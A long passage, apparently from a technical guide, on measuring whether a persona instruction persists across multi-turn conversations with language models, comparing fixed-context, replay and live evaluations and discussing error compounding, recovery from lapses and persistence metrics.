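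### Do real models behave like this?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated these two chances for several behaviours by giving three open models sequences of similar questions and recording whether each reply showed the behaviour. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after a non-refusal. The gap, a − b, was 0.57 for refusal but only 0.12 and 0.13 for hallucination, so the persistence of one behaviour doesn't reliably predict the persistence of another.

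A gap like this doesn't prove that one reply influences the next. Suppose 90% of users are easy, and the nonchalant assistant never lapses with them. The other 10% are distressed, and with them it adheres 70% of the time, whatever it said before. Overall adherence is 97%. An analyst who pooled the transcripts would find 98% adherence after an adherent reply and 70% after a lapse, even though earlier replies had no effect, because every lapse comes from a conversation with a distressed user.

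To check for this, Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed and varied the behaviour that preceded it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.17 on SORRY-Bench and 0.05 on Do-Not-Answer, a second set of unsafe requests, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 in the main analysis. The two analyses aren't fully comparable, because the main one averages three models and the check uses only questions that had received both kinds of response. Still, much of the raw gap probably came from similar questions arriving one after another. The previous reply still had some influence, but much less than it had appeared to have in the transcripts.

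Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, manipulated the history directly. The models they tested looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total over many turns, a task that required no planning and was very easy at the first step. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate over long, correct histories, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

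Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), in its summary of this work, also credits thinking with removing the effect. That is encouraging, as many current models reason this way. But Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. The result may not carry over to personas, because ignoring old answers works well for adding numbers, but keeping a persona partly means continuing as before.

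### The compounding-error bound

The worry about a model's own mistakes is older than chatbots. It arose in imitation learning, where a program learns from examples to copy an expert's decisions. If a driving program is trained on an expert's laps, its examples cover only the parts of the track that the expert reached. Once the program drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of what to do there and may drift further.

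*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the program's average error rate is ε in the situations the expert reaches, and each of T steps adds a loss between 0 and 1, then the program's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

The chance that the program makes a first error somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After that error, it could incur the full cost at every remaining step, and at most T steps remain. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound T²ε. If errors didn't compound, the expected cost would be only Tε.

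For the nonchalant assistant, ε is 0.03. Over 20 replies the bound allows 12 lapses, compared with 0.6 without compounding. The worst row of the two-state table gives 4.7 lapses. For conversations longer than 33 replies, the bound T²ε is greater than the number of replies, T, so it gives no information.

The expected number of lapses can grow with T². Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen (2006), whose formula for the expected number of mistakes is exactly what the two-state chain gives when b = 1 − a. With a = 0.97, each lapsed reply would then have only a 3% chance of being followed by an adherent one. The chance of a lapse rises by nearly three percentage points with each of the first few replies, so the total at first grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. It reaches 4.4 lapses in 20 replies, and adherence eventually settles at 50%.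 If b is 0.40 instead, the total soon grows linearly, at about seven lapses per 100 replies.

The bound covers every possible b, including values that no one has observed in the model under test, so it is not a forecast. Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound, uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. In this bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the program itself reaches, which a test on gold contexts doesn't measure.

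Later theory has made quadratic growth look less inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. If the learner can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step, the bound for a deterministic expert grows only linearly with T when each step has its own penalty. However, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that when the learner can't represent the expert, its error relative to the best available model can grow with the length of the sequence.

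Neither result settles the question for a persona, because a one-sentence instruction has no expert whose conversations the model learned to copy, and the theorems apply to it only by analogy. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that the divergence between a model's replies and those of a reference model fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit. The two-state chain also levels off whenever b is above zero, though possibly at a bad level.

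### Recovery from corrupted text

Language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. During training, a model predicts each *token* (a word or part of a word) from real text, but in use it predicts from tokens it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias* and disagree about how much damage it does.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that GPT-2's accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length of the text it generated. They had the model continue Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens and measured its errors against a version fine-tuned on such text. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, did not reflect this growth. It is effectively a fixed-context test for tokens, because the model predicts each one from the true preceding text. Its logarithm correlated almost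 perfectly with the average error on real text (0.9997) but much less with the error per token on the model's own text (0.40).

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares a model's continuations of real text with continuations of the model's own text. Human raters scored the continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency, and the gap didn't clearly widen as the preceding text grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of the preceding text did more harm, but the damage faded as the model kept writing. The paper suggests that this ability to recover prevents errors from accumulating.

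Part of the disagreement may come from how tokens were chosen. He and colleagues mostly drew them at random according to the model's probabilities. Arora and colleagues found that this method produced 39% more error than there would have been without accumulation, while always choosing the most probable token produced 61% more. Arora and colleagues also studied much longer passages. Both results can hold for the models tested, but neither supports a general rule that errors must accumulate or that models must recover.

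More importantly, both experiments concern tokens, whereas a lapse in a conversation is a whole message that is fluent and grammatical but has the wrong tone. A model's return to normal English after a jumble of words doesn't show that it would return to nonchalance after a warning about eviction. Neither experiment had a second speaker, who might prolong the lapse by asking about it or end it by changing the subject.

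### When a model's own replies strengthen the condition

The own-reply path can also help. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models copy their own previous responses, just as they can copy borrowed ones. This is a fault in an agent that should be trying new actions, but it could be an advantage for a persona.

Models' replies seem to resemble their earlier ones whether or not the earlier ones were good. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that final answers resembled the preceding response just as strongly after poor histories as after good ones. The tendency that prolongs a lapse can therefore also prolong adherence. However, keeping a model's earlier replies in the history doesn't always help; *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave better answers when they were left out.

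Because of this reinforcement, a fixed-context test can underestimate adherence in live conversation. Suppose the recorded conversations feature an ordinary assistant with no persona, and the model replies nonchalantly to 80% of them. If a plain turn affects the model in the same way as a lapse, the test has measured b rather than a. With b = 0.80 and a = 0.97, long-run adherence is 0.80/(0.03 + 0.80), or 96%. Live adherence would be higher because the model would soon have its own nonchalant replies as context instead of another assistant's plain ones.

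In the two-state model, long-run adherence is always a weighted average of a and b. An evaluator can estimate a from contexts in which the assistant always adheres and b from contexts in which it always lapses. If a is larger, it is the upper limit on long-run adherence and b is the lower limit. Scores of 97% and 80% leave little to worry about, since even the lower limit is high. With scores of 97% and 10%, the range is too wide for the fixed-context test to show how well the model adheres over a long conversation.

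Self-reinforcement doesn't necessarily favour the persona, though. When Ko and Geiping paired each model with a copy of itself, the conversations began alike and then settled into a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when they replaced the opposing debate roles with a neutral one. A persona that differs from the model's usual style may be harder to maintain because of this tendency, and a few replies that express the persona only weakly could reinforce the usual style.

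### When turn scores predict a conversation

The 97% carries over unchanged if a and b are equal, because the previous reply then makes no difference. To test whether they are equal, the evaluator can take the gold contexts and replace the assistant's last turn with a lapse, leaving the user's messages alone. The lapse has to fit the user's next message and should preferably be one that the model produced in another run. Editing contexts is more efficient than waiting for lapses to occur, since with a = 0.97 and b = 0.40, 100 conversations of 20 replies each would contain only about 130 lapses.

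If a and b differ, the formula can still convert them into a prediction, but only under stronger assumptions, including that nothing before the previous reply matters. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three steps back also had some influence, though less than the latest one. In the reasoning games of *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a model that had just made an error was wrong again in the next round about 65–70% of the time, and by the fifth round the figure was close to 100%. Hard games probably account for some of that rise. But if a model is less likely to recover from a long lapse than from a short one, a single b will make the prediction too optimistic. The evaluator can test for this by comparing contexts that end in one lapse with contexts that end in three.

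The formula also assumes that a and b stay the same as the conversation gets longer. A persona can fade even when no single reply is an obvious lapse, perhaps because the accumulating dialogue dilutes the persona description, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest. An evaluator can check whether a falls by comparing early and late contexts that are equally nonchalant. The formula further assumes that a and b are about the same for different kinds of user. If distressed users account for most of the lapses, the evaluator should estimate a and b separately for them, because the average will describe neither them nor other users well.

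User reactions are harder to check with recorded material. The prediction assumes that a person who has just read a lapse writes the same sort of message as one who hasn't. The evaluator can estimate b in both replay and live tests, using the same opening messages. If the model recovers from 40% of lapses in replay but only 10% with live users, the users' reactions are keeping the lapses going.

Errors by the judge can produce the same patterns. Suppose the model never lapses, but the judge wrongly rejects 3% of its replies at random. The measured a is 0.97, and because the next reply will usually pass, b also appears to be 0.97. If the model does have a few long lapses, these false rejections would make its recovery look faster than it is. Someone should read the rejected replies and the replies on either side of them.

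The most convincing check is to make a prediction and test it. In their study of repeated maths questions, He and colleagues estimated the two chances from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. After the "Think again" follow-up, the prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.76 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their user sent the same words every time, which makes constant chances about as likely as they can be in a conversation. For the nonchalant assistant, an evaluator could predict adherence at reply 20 from the edited contexts and then test the prediction in 50 live conversations. At around 78% adherence, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, small enough to distinguish a model that is nonchalant 93% of the time at that reply from one that is nonchalant 62% of the time.

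## Replaying recorded user messages with the model's own replies

In a replay test, the evaluator sends the model the user's messages from a recorded conversation one at a time and keeps the model's own replies in the history. This is a compromise between a fixed-context test and a live test. The nonchalant assistant has to continue after its own lapses, but no person or simulated user has to take part.

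### How a replay works

The reply at turn t depends on the condition, the recorded user messages so far and everything the model itself has written:

rₜ ~ f(c, (U₁, r₁, …, Uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), Uₜ)

The evaluator replaces the recorded assistant's replies with the model's own. The baseline run uses the same user messages without the condition and builds up a different history. A difference between the two runs at a late reply therefore combines the condition's direct effect with its effect through the model's earlier replies.

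A judge can score every reply or only the last one. Scoring the last one is enough if the conversation leads up to a single answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. For a persona, scoring every reply is worthwhile because the evaluator otherwise can't see when the model first lapses and whether it recovers.

Counting the conversations without any lapse would miss most of what a replay adds. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested models that tracked users' requests in service dialogues. At each turn, the model received either the correct record from the previous turn or the record it had produced itself. It was less accurate per turn with its own record, but the share of dialogues without a single error was identical, as expected, because the two histories differ only after the first error.

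"Replay" can also refer to a fixed-context test. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a benchmark for software that chooses which model answers each message, has a "static replay" track built from 3,996 recorded conversations. In that track, the models answered every message in its original context. Readers should therefore check whose replies were in the history before relying on a published replay result.

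### Recorded questions that stop making sense

The recorded user was responding to somebody else, so their messages may not fit the model's replies. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how much this matters for the question-answering systems of the time, which were far weaker than current models.

Li, Gao and colleagues tested four models that answer a person's questions about a passage the person can't see. The models either copy words from the passage or report that they can't answer. QuAC, a standard dataset, contains recorded conversations of this kind between two people. BERT, a simple baseline, read the previous two exchanges, while GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD had more elaborate ways of relating a question to the earlier conversation.

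They also had crowd workers talk to the models about 100 of the passages. Each worker asked between 8 and 12 questions, then read the passage and judged the answers. These judgments were unreliable because workers tended to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. Two more annotators therefore checked each answer, and the majority decided. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers.

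| How the evaluators obtained the score | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded questions, gold history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Recorded questions, model's own history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own history, with unclear questions rewritten | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversations, judged by people | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The first three rows give F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, while the last row gives the percentage of answers that people judged correct. Only the order of the models, not their scores, can be compared across the two measures.

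All four models did worse with their own answers in the history than with the gold answers. GraphFlow lost 15.3 points and the others lost between 6.5 and 8.6. As a result, GraphFlow went from 1.7 points ahead of BERT with gold history to 5.0 points behind, and people also rated it 1.6 points lower than BERT. Replay therefore ranked this pair as people did, unlike the fixed-context test. But this is only one reversed pair among four models, and replay also overstated the gap between ExCorD and HAM, putting ExCorD 4.0 points ahead when people rated the two almost equally.

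The reversal came from unanswerable questions, since GraphFlow beat BERT on answerable ones in all three kinds of test. GraphFlow used a separate component to decide whether the passage contained an answer. It recognised 59.3% of unanswerable questions with gold history but only 33.0% with its own history, while the other models' rates fell by at most 7 percentage points. The weakness was real, but replay exaggerated it, because GraphFlow recognised 72.5% of unanswerable questions in the live conversations.

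People also asked different questions depending on the model. About a third of their questions to BERT, HAM and ExCorD were unanswerable, compared with 20.6% of those to GraphFlow. Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that GraphFlow's share was lower because it nearly always gave some answer, right or wrong, that the questioner could follow up. A replay asks every model the same recorded questions, 20.2% of which are unanswerable, so it doesn't capture how a model's answers affect what people ask next.

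To see what replay did to the questions themselves, the researchers went through 100 recorded conversations with ExCorD's answers in place of the human ones. They found that 23% of the questions had become invalid, in one of three ways:

| Problem | Share of invalid questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word no longer refers to anything | 44.0% | The human answer named a band's first song, but the model couldn't answer. The next question is "How did it fare?" |
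| The question doesn't follow from the conversation | 39.1% | The next question mentions Billy Graham's mumps, which the model's answer had left out. |
| The correct answer is different | 16.9% | The next question concerns "this change in crew". The human answer reported that a musician had joined the band, and the model's that another had left. |

About half of these problems would have occurred even with a better model. Of the questions with a word that no longer referred to anything, 37.0% followed an answer that was correct but different from the recorded one. Another 13.6% referred to a detail in the human answer that the model's shorter answer didn't include.

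Li, Gao and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. A program worked out what each pronoun or description referred to, once with the human answers in the history and once with the model's. If the results differed, it replaced the expression with the name it had originally stood for, so that "How did it fare?" would name the song. The program's precision and recall were both 72%, so 28% of the questions it flagged were fine and it missed 28% of the invalid ones. It addressed only unclear references, not the other two problems.

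Rewriting helped a little, changing each model's overall score by at most 1.4 points and leaving their ranking the same. The researchers also compared the models in pairs, passage by passage, and counted how often automatic and human evaluation favored the same model. Rewriting improved agreement for most pairs, but for two of the pairs with GraphFlow, agreement was higher without it. No automatic method reached 70% agreement for any pair. Substituting questions that people had written to stand on their own usually worked less well than automatic rewriting, apparently because those questions were longer and introduced extra information.

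Current models handle unclear messages better because they can ask what the user means. In a replay, though, the next recorded message won't answer the question. When the recorded user tells the nonchalant assistant "I did, an hour ago" and the assistant has only recommended reading the lease, a puzzled "Did what?" is reasonable, but the judge may still count it as a lapse.

Conditioning a model can also make the recorded user messages no longer fit the conversation. Nonchalant replies, for example, are short and leave out details that the recorded user may ask about. Suppose that 25% of the user's messages no longer fit in the run with the instruction to be nonchalant, and 10% in the run without it. If the conditioned model is nonchalant in 90% of its replies to messages that fit but only 60% of its replies to the rest, it scores 82.5%. It would have scored 87% if only 10% of the messages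 no longer fit. The evaluator should therefore have someone mark the messages that no longer fit and report the rate for each run separately.

### Equal averages, different verdicts

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen, replayed and reactive conversations using recent models. Its benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of requirements that build up over a conversation. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery agrees to a series of commitments with a nearby coffee shop, then asks for a plan to carry them all out. A reply passes only if it recognises that two part-time employees can't do the work.

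They ran the same 200 cases in four ways:

| How the conversation came about | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| The model writes only the final reply to a frozen history | 32.5% |
| The model replies throughout to frozen user messages | 35.0% |
| The model talks with a simulated user that reacts to it | 36.5% |
| The model replies throughout to messages from fixed templates | 43.5% |

The templates made the test easier because they state each fact exactly as the scenario prescribes, whereas a simulated user may paraphrase a fact or leave it out. An evaluator who writes the user messages by hand could make the test too easy in the same way.

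Of the 200 cases, 70 passed in one test and 73 in the other. These similar totals make replay look like an excellent substitute for a reactive user, but the same cases may not have passed in both tests. The tests could disagree on as few as three cases, if all 70 were among the 73, or as many as 143, if none were.

Two methods with similar totals can disagree on many individual items, as happened in one of Lai and colleagues' comparisons. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 128 items twice, once by choosing a complete answer and once by building it up in steps. It got 28 right the first way and 37 the second, but only six items were right both times, so switching to the second method lost 22 successes and gained 31 others.

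Chen and colleagues looked beyond the averages at individual scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each after its own conversation with the simulated user. They gave the second model the first model's conversation and checked whether the second model's verdict changed to match the first's. In one version, the second model received only the user messages and wrote all the replies itself, as in a replay test. In the other, it received the whole history and wrote only the final reply.

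| Change in the second model's verdict | User messages only | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| From fail to pass, after a conversation in which the first model passed | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| From pass to fail, after a conversation in which the first model failed | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Either change, when a model got its own earlier conversation back | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The user messages alone changed about half of the verdicts, and adding the other model's replies raised that share by only 6 to 17 percentage points. A simulated user who has been warned about overcommitment writes different messages from one who has been encouraged, and those differences remain when another model receives the messages. Because verdicts changed in both directions, the gains and losses could largely cancel out in the average.

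Chen and colleagues chose pairs where the models had disagreed, because a verdict can only move towards another model's verdict if the two differ to begin with. These percentages therefore don't mean that a replay gets half of all verdicts wrong. If two models disagreed on 20% of scenarios and half of those verdicts moved, that would be 10% of all scenarios. The percentages also don't cover how often a transferred conversation changes the verdict when two models agree, so the rate across all scenarios could be higher or lower than these percentages.

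The control with the model's own conversation is also limited. It shows that a model given the same user messages again nearly always gets the same verdict, but it doesn't measure how often a second live conversation between the same model and the same simulated user would have ended differently. Some of the models that failed may have been close to passing, and almost any new conversation might have changed their verdict. Some of the changes in verdict could therefore come from having a different conversation rather than from anything specific to the other model.

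An evaluator who compares replay with live testing should count the cases that pass both, only one, or neither. The evaluator should also run each test twice, since some disagreement is random. If every case had a 36% chance of passing, two runs of the same test would disagree on 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 46%, of the cases. If instead 36% of cases always passed and the rest always failed, the two runs would never disagree. Disagreement between replay and live testing is evidence against replay only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between repeated runs of the same test.

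The choice of recordings also affects the results. Users who talked to a calm human writer will be calmer than users who talked to an alarming chatbot, and the nonchalant assistant would benefit from that calm in every replay. It makes sense to use recordings from several sources and report the results for each source separately.

### Editing the model's earlier replies

Replay also lets the evaluator change something the model wrote earlier, keep every user message the same, and see what happens later in the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues did this on a large scale in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, testing five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

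The researchers used 627 tasks, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, and split each into pieces of information that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. All five models did worse this way than when they got the full instruction at once. To find out whether the models' own replies contributed to the decline, the researchers took the completed conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

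Removing the model's own replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). This small average gain combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. Four of the models gained on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149.

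On pass/fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. This changed 26% of the results but raised the overall success rate by less than 6 points. Here too, the average change was small even though many individual results changed, but some of them would have changed if the model had simply written its last reply again.

The edit also made the history much shorter, which could have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers compared the single word with the same word repeated to the length of the original reply, on 264 conversations. The gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with the repeated word, so length, at least as counted in words, doesn't explain the effect.

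Next they selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the full instruction, and replaced one of its replies at a time with "Acknowledged". They kept everything before that reply and had the model write new replies to the remaining recorded messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. For pass-or-fail tasks, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success in 48.4% of the conversations.

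Some of those improvements may be due to chance, so the figures don't show how many failures a single bad reply caused. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and so about six chances to improve, and a conversation that has already failed a pass-or-fail task can only stay the same or get better. If simply rerunning a conversation had a 10% chance of success, six reruns would produce at least one success 47% of the time. The improvement rate for individual replacements was lower. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% made it worse.

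The researchers checked for this in 40 Qwen3-14B conversations. They reran each one from the same point with the original reply in place and compared the result with the edited version. The edited versions still scored 0.085 higher on average, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the plain rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. This is good evidence that single replies affect what comes later, although most don't affect the final score.

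The reruns also gave inconsistent results, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. When they repeated 60 of the interventions with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. A replay therefore needs several runs per conversation even at this setting.

The same method would work for the nonchalant assistant. The evaluator can replace its alarming remark about the lease with a calm one, replay the remaining messages, and compare the later replies with those from an unedited rerun. The replacement needs some care, because "Acknowledged" is neutral in a maths problem but is also rather nonchalant, and it would count as perfect adherence to an instruction to write short replies. The comparison also leaves out any change in the user, who sends the same messages in every rerun whether the assistant has just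 been calm or alarming. The effect of a lapse on a real conversation could therefore be larger or smaller.

A smaller study, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), found much larger effects. It gave three models 48 maths problems from the same collection of split-up tasks, with the pieces in a fixed order. In one run the model's replies stayed in the history, and in the other the model saw only the user's messages.

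| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 21 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 10 points |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 29 points |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Across all three models, there were 34 cases that a model solved only without its replies and 5 that it solved only with them, so leaving out the replies fairly clearly helped overall.

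Mistral-7B's failures illustrate how a model's earlier replies can lead it to repeat itself. The model had to end each reply with either an answer or a statement that it needed more information. After correctly stating for several turns that it needed more, Mistral-7B tended to do so again at the last turn, when it had everything. In the same way, a model could keep to a persona or keep repeating a lapse from it.

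The two studies don't agree on the size of the effect. Li, Li and colleagues found that removing the models' replies made little difference on maths problems, perhaps because they used stronger models than Şenol did, or because Şenol's two permitted endings were so easy to copy. Şenol also removed the replies without leaving a placeholder, which changes the length and layout of the history as well as its content. Neither study's figure would be a sensible estimate of the effect for a different model, let alone for a persona.

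Şenol ran a second experiment with 100-turn conversations, in which the user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asked a question each time. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the models got a correct summary of the situation instead of the conversation history, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 points higher. But the summary also shortened the text and supplied the correct facts, as well as removing the models' mistakes, so this comparison doesn't show that the models' own replies caused the drop.

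### Keeping the model's reply only while it fits

Researchers who test agents that operate a phone have a similar problem. A recording contains the screen that appeared after each of an expert's taps, so if the model taps something else, the next recorded screen is wrong. To address this, they keep the model's own steps only while they match the recording, a method often called semi-online evaluation.

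Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, stop the test at the first mismatch and record how much of the task the model completed. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, instead replace the wrong step in the history with the expert's step and continue to the end of the recording.

Both groups compared their scores with success rates on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out tasks on a live system. Lu and colleagues' score accounted for 93% of the variance between models in live success, compared with 47% for a test with the expert's history. However, their main results give both the score and the live success rate for only 11 models, several of them versions of the same one. Across six models, Qu and colleagues' score also tracked live success more closely than a score based on a fixed history did, but they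 describe their method as an approximation that can't replace live tests.

In Qu and colleagues' version, the models did slightly better with their own history than with the expert's, by between 0.05 and 3.7 points on average. The question-answering models' scores, in contrast, fell with their own history. The difference is probably because Qu's design keeps only the correct steps, so the history contains the model's own style and reasoning but none of its failures.

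If the evaluator keeps nonchalant replies and replaces lapses, the model never has to recover from a lapse, which is a serious drawback in a test of whether a persona lasts. In the two-state model, such a test estimates a, the chance of adhering after an adherent reply, but not b, the chance of recovering after a lapse. Stopping at the first lapse has the same result.

A better rule for conversation would be to keep the model's reply, nonchalant or not, as long as the user's next message still makes sense after it. For example, "This could breach your lease, so write to the landlord tonight" is a lapse from nonchalance, but the user's next message, "I did, an hour ago", still follows from it. The judge who decides whether the message fits should not also score adherence, and should work from written criteria, because a conversational reply can't be checked against a single correct action,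 such as tapping a particular button.

When the next recorded user message doesn't fit the model's reply, the evaluator has three options, each with a drawback. If the evaluator stops the conversation, the late turns come only from conversations in which the model stayed close to the recorded assistant. If 23% of follow-up messages were invalid and the problems arose independently, only about one conversation in ten would get through ten messages. Inserting the recorded reply keeps the conversation going, but it adds a turn the model didn't write, which may be a good example for the model to copy. Rewriting the user's message keeps the model's own history intact, but every rewrite makes the test more like one with a simulated user. Whichever option the evaluator chooses, the results should include the share of the model's own replies still in the history at each turn.

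### When replay is enough

Replay works best when the user would have sent the same messages whatever the model replied. In Şenol's warehouse conversations, for example, a delivery arrives whether or not the model answered the last question correctly. Fixed interviews, questionnaires and lists of unrelated requests also suit replay. An evaluator could ask the nonchalant assistant about rent, then a burnt dinner, then a missed train. The model's replies would still accumulate in the conversation, but none of the user's messages would depend on them.

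Real conversations contain a fair number of such messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* classified 36.4% of user turns in chats with language models as self-contained. Others depend only on the user's earlier messages. For instance, one user asked for a storage design and then added requirements, which a model could apply without seeing its first attempt. Some messages make no sense after a different reply, such as a user's complaint that "the second one" in a list of references doesn't work.

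A message can make sense on its own and still be a reaction to the previous reply. "Can he evict me while I'm in hospital?" is clear without the history, but a user who had just received a relaxed answer might never have asked it. Selecting self-contained messages solves the problem of broken references, but it doesn't make the recorded messages a good substitute for what a user would have written to the model being tested. The evaluator should select messages before the test and use the same selection in every condition. If the evaluator discards messages afterwards because they didn't fit a particular reply, each condition ends up with a different set of conversations.

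Replay is also enough for some narrower claims. It can show whether a new version of a model recovers from its lapses less often than the old one, or whether one persona instruction wears off sooner than another. It suits early development, when the evaluator wants to discard the weakest of twenty instructions before paying for live tests. Fixed user messages are an advantage in these cases because every candidate receives the same ones, although the misfit rates still need checking.

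Replay is a poor choice when the condition is meant to change the user. An assistant that should calm people down can't do so in a replay, because its replies don't affect the recorded user's anxiety. Replay also puts models that ask questions at a disadvantage. *MultiTurnRoute* makes this point about its interactive track, where asking for clarification can lead to different later turns than completing the task at once. A recorded user doesn't supply the clarification, so the model has to continue without it or ask again.

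An evaluator who is unsure whether users' reactions matter can check with a modest number of live conversations. For each of 100 opening messages, the model has two live conversations and one replay of a recording that begins the same way. A judge decides whether the persona lasted in each. If the replay result differs from a live result about as often as the two live results differ from each other, and the differences go equally in both directions, replay is probably good enough for that model and that kind of user. If the persona lasts in 80 replays but only 60 live conversations, the evaluator should rely on the live result.

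## Measuring whether a condition lasts through a conversation

The evaluator has to define "lasted" before a judge can decide whether a persona lasted. Suppose the nonchalant assistant writes 20 replies, four of which alarm the user. If those four are spread through the conversation, the assistant is usually relaxed, but if they are the last four, it has probably lost the persona. Mean adherence is 80% in both cases, so the evaluator can't use it to distinguish them.

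### Four measures of persistence

In this invented example, a judge rates each reply for nonchalance from 1 to 5 and counts any score below 3 as a lapse. Replies that meet the condition all score 4.5, the target. Lapses score 2.5, the same as replies from the unconditioned baseline. Model A lapses at replies 3, 8, 13 and 18, and Model B at replies 17 to 20.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
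| Mean score, all replies | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mean score, replies 1–5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Mean score, replies 16–20 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| First lapse | Reply 3 | Reply 17 |
| Recovery | At the next reply, every time | None by reply 20 |
| Distance below the target, replies 16–20 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Distance above the baseline, replies 16–20 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Model B is better for a short exchange about late rent, but Model A is better for a long conversation of complaints about a landlord, even though it lapses much sooner.

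Average adherence at each reply number can be misleading if conversations differ in length. If alarmed users leave early, only the calmer conversations reach reply 20, and average adherence may rise even though the model hasn't improved. The evaluator should report how many conversations each average includes.

The time to the first lapse is unknown for a conversation that ends without one. Dropping such conversations would make the model look worse than it is. Instead, the evaluator can calculate, for each reply, the share of conversations that lapse there among those that reach it without a lapse. If 80 conversations reach reply 10 without a lapse and 4 lapse there, the chance of a first lapse at that reply is 5%. Multiplying the chances of getting through each reply without a lapse gives the share of conversations still free of lapses at any point. This calculation assumes that users don't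 end conversations because of how the model behaves.

The simplest measure of recovery is the share of lapses after which the model's next reply is adherent, which is b in the two-state example. The evaluator can also report the share of lapses followed by a recovery within three replies. A lapse at reply 19 of 20 has only one reply after it, so it shouldn't count as a failure to recover.

The distances from the target and the baseline look redundant in the table, because they always add up to 2. They give different information once the judge scores more than one trait. Ko and Geiping used a suitable calculation to measure how far one debating model moved towards another. For a persona, let T be the target scores, B the baseline scores at the same point in the conversation, and x the model's scores:

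α = (x − T)·(B − T) / |B − T|²

δ = |x − T − α(B − T)| / |B − T|

The value of α is 0 at the target and 1 at the baseline. The second quantity, δ, measures movement in any other direction. Suppose the target scores are 4.5 for nonchalance and 3 for warmth, and the baseline scores are 2.5 and 4. A model that scores 3.5 on both has α = 0.5 and δ = 0, so it is halfway back to being an ordinary assistant. A model that scores 4 for nonchalance and 2 for warmth has α = 0 and δ = 0.5, so it has become colder than the target without reverting toward the baseline. A reminder to be nonchalant might help the first model but make the second one worse.

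### Scoring replies and asking probe questions

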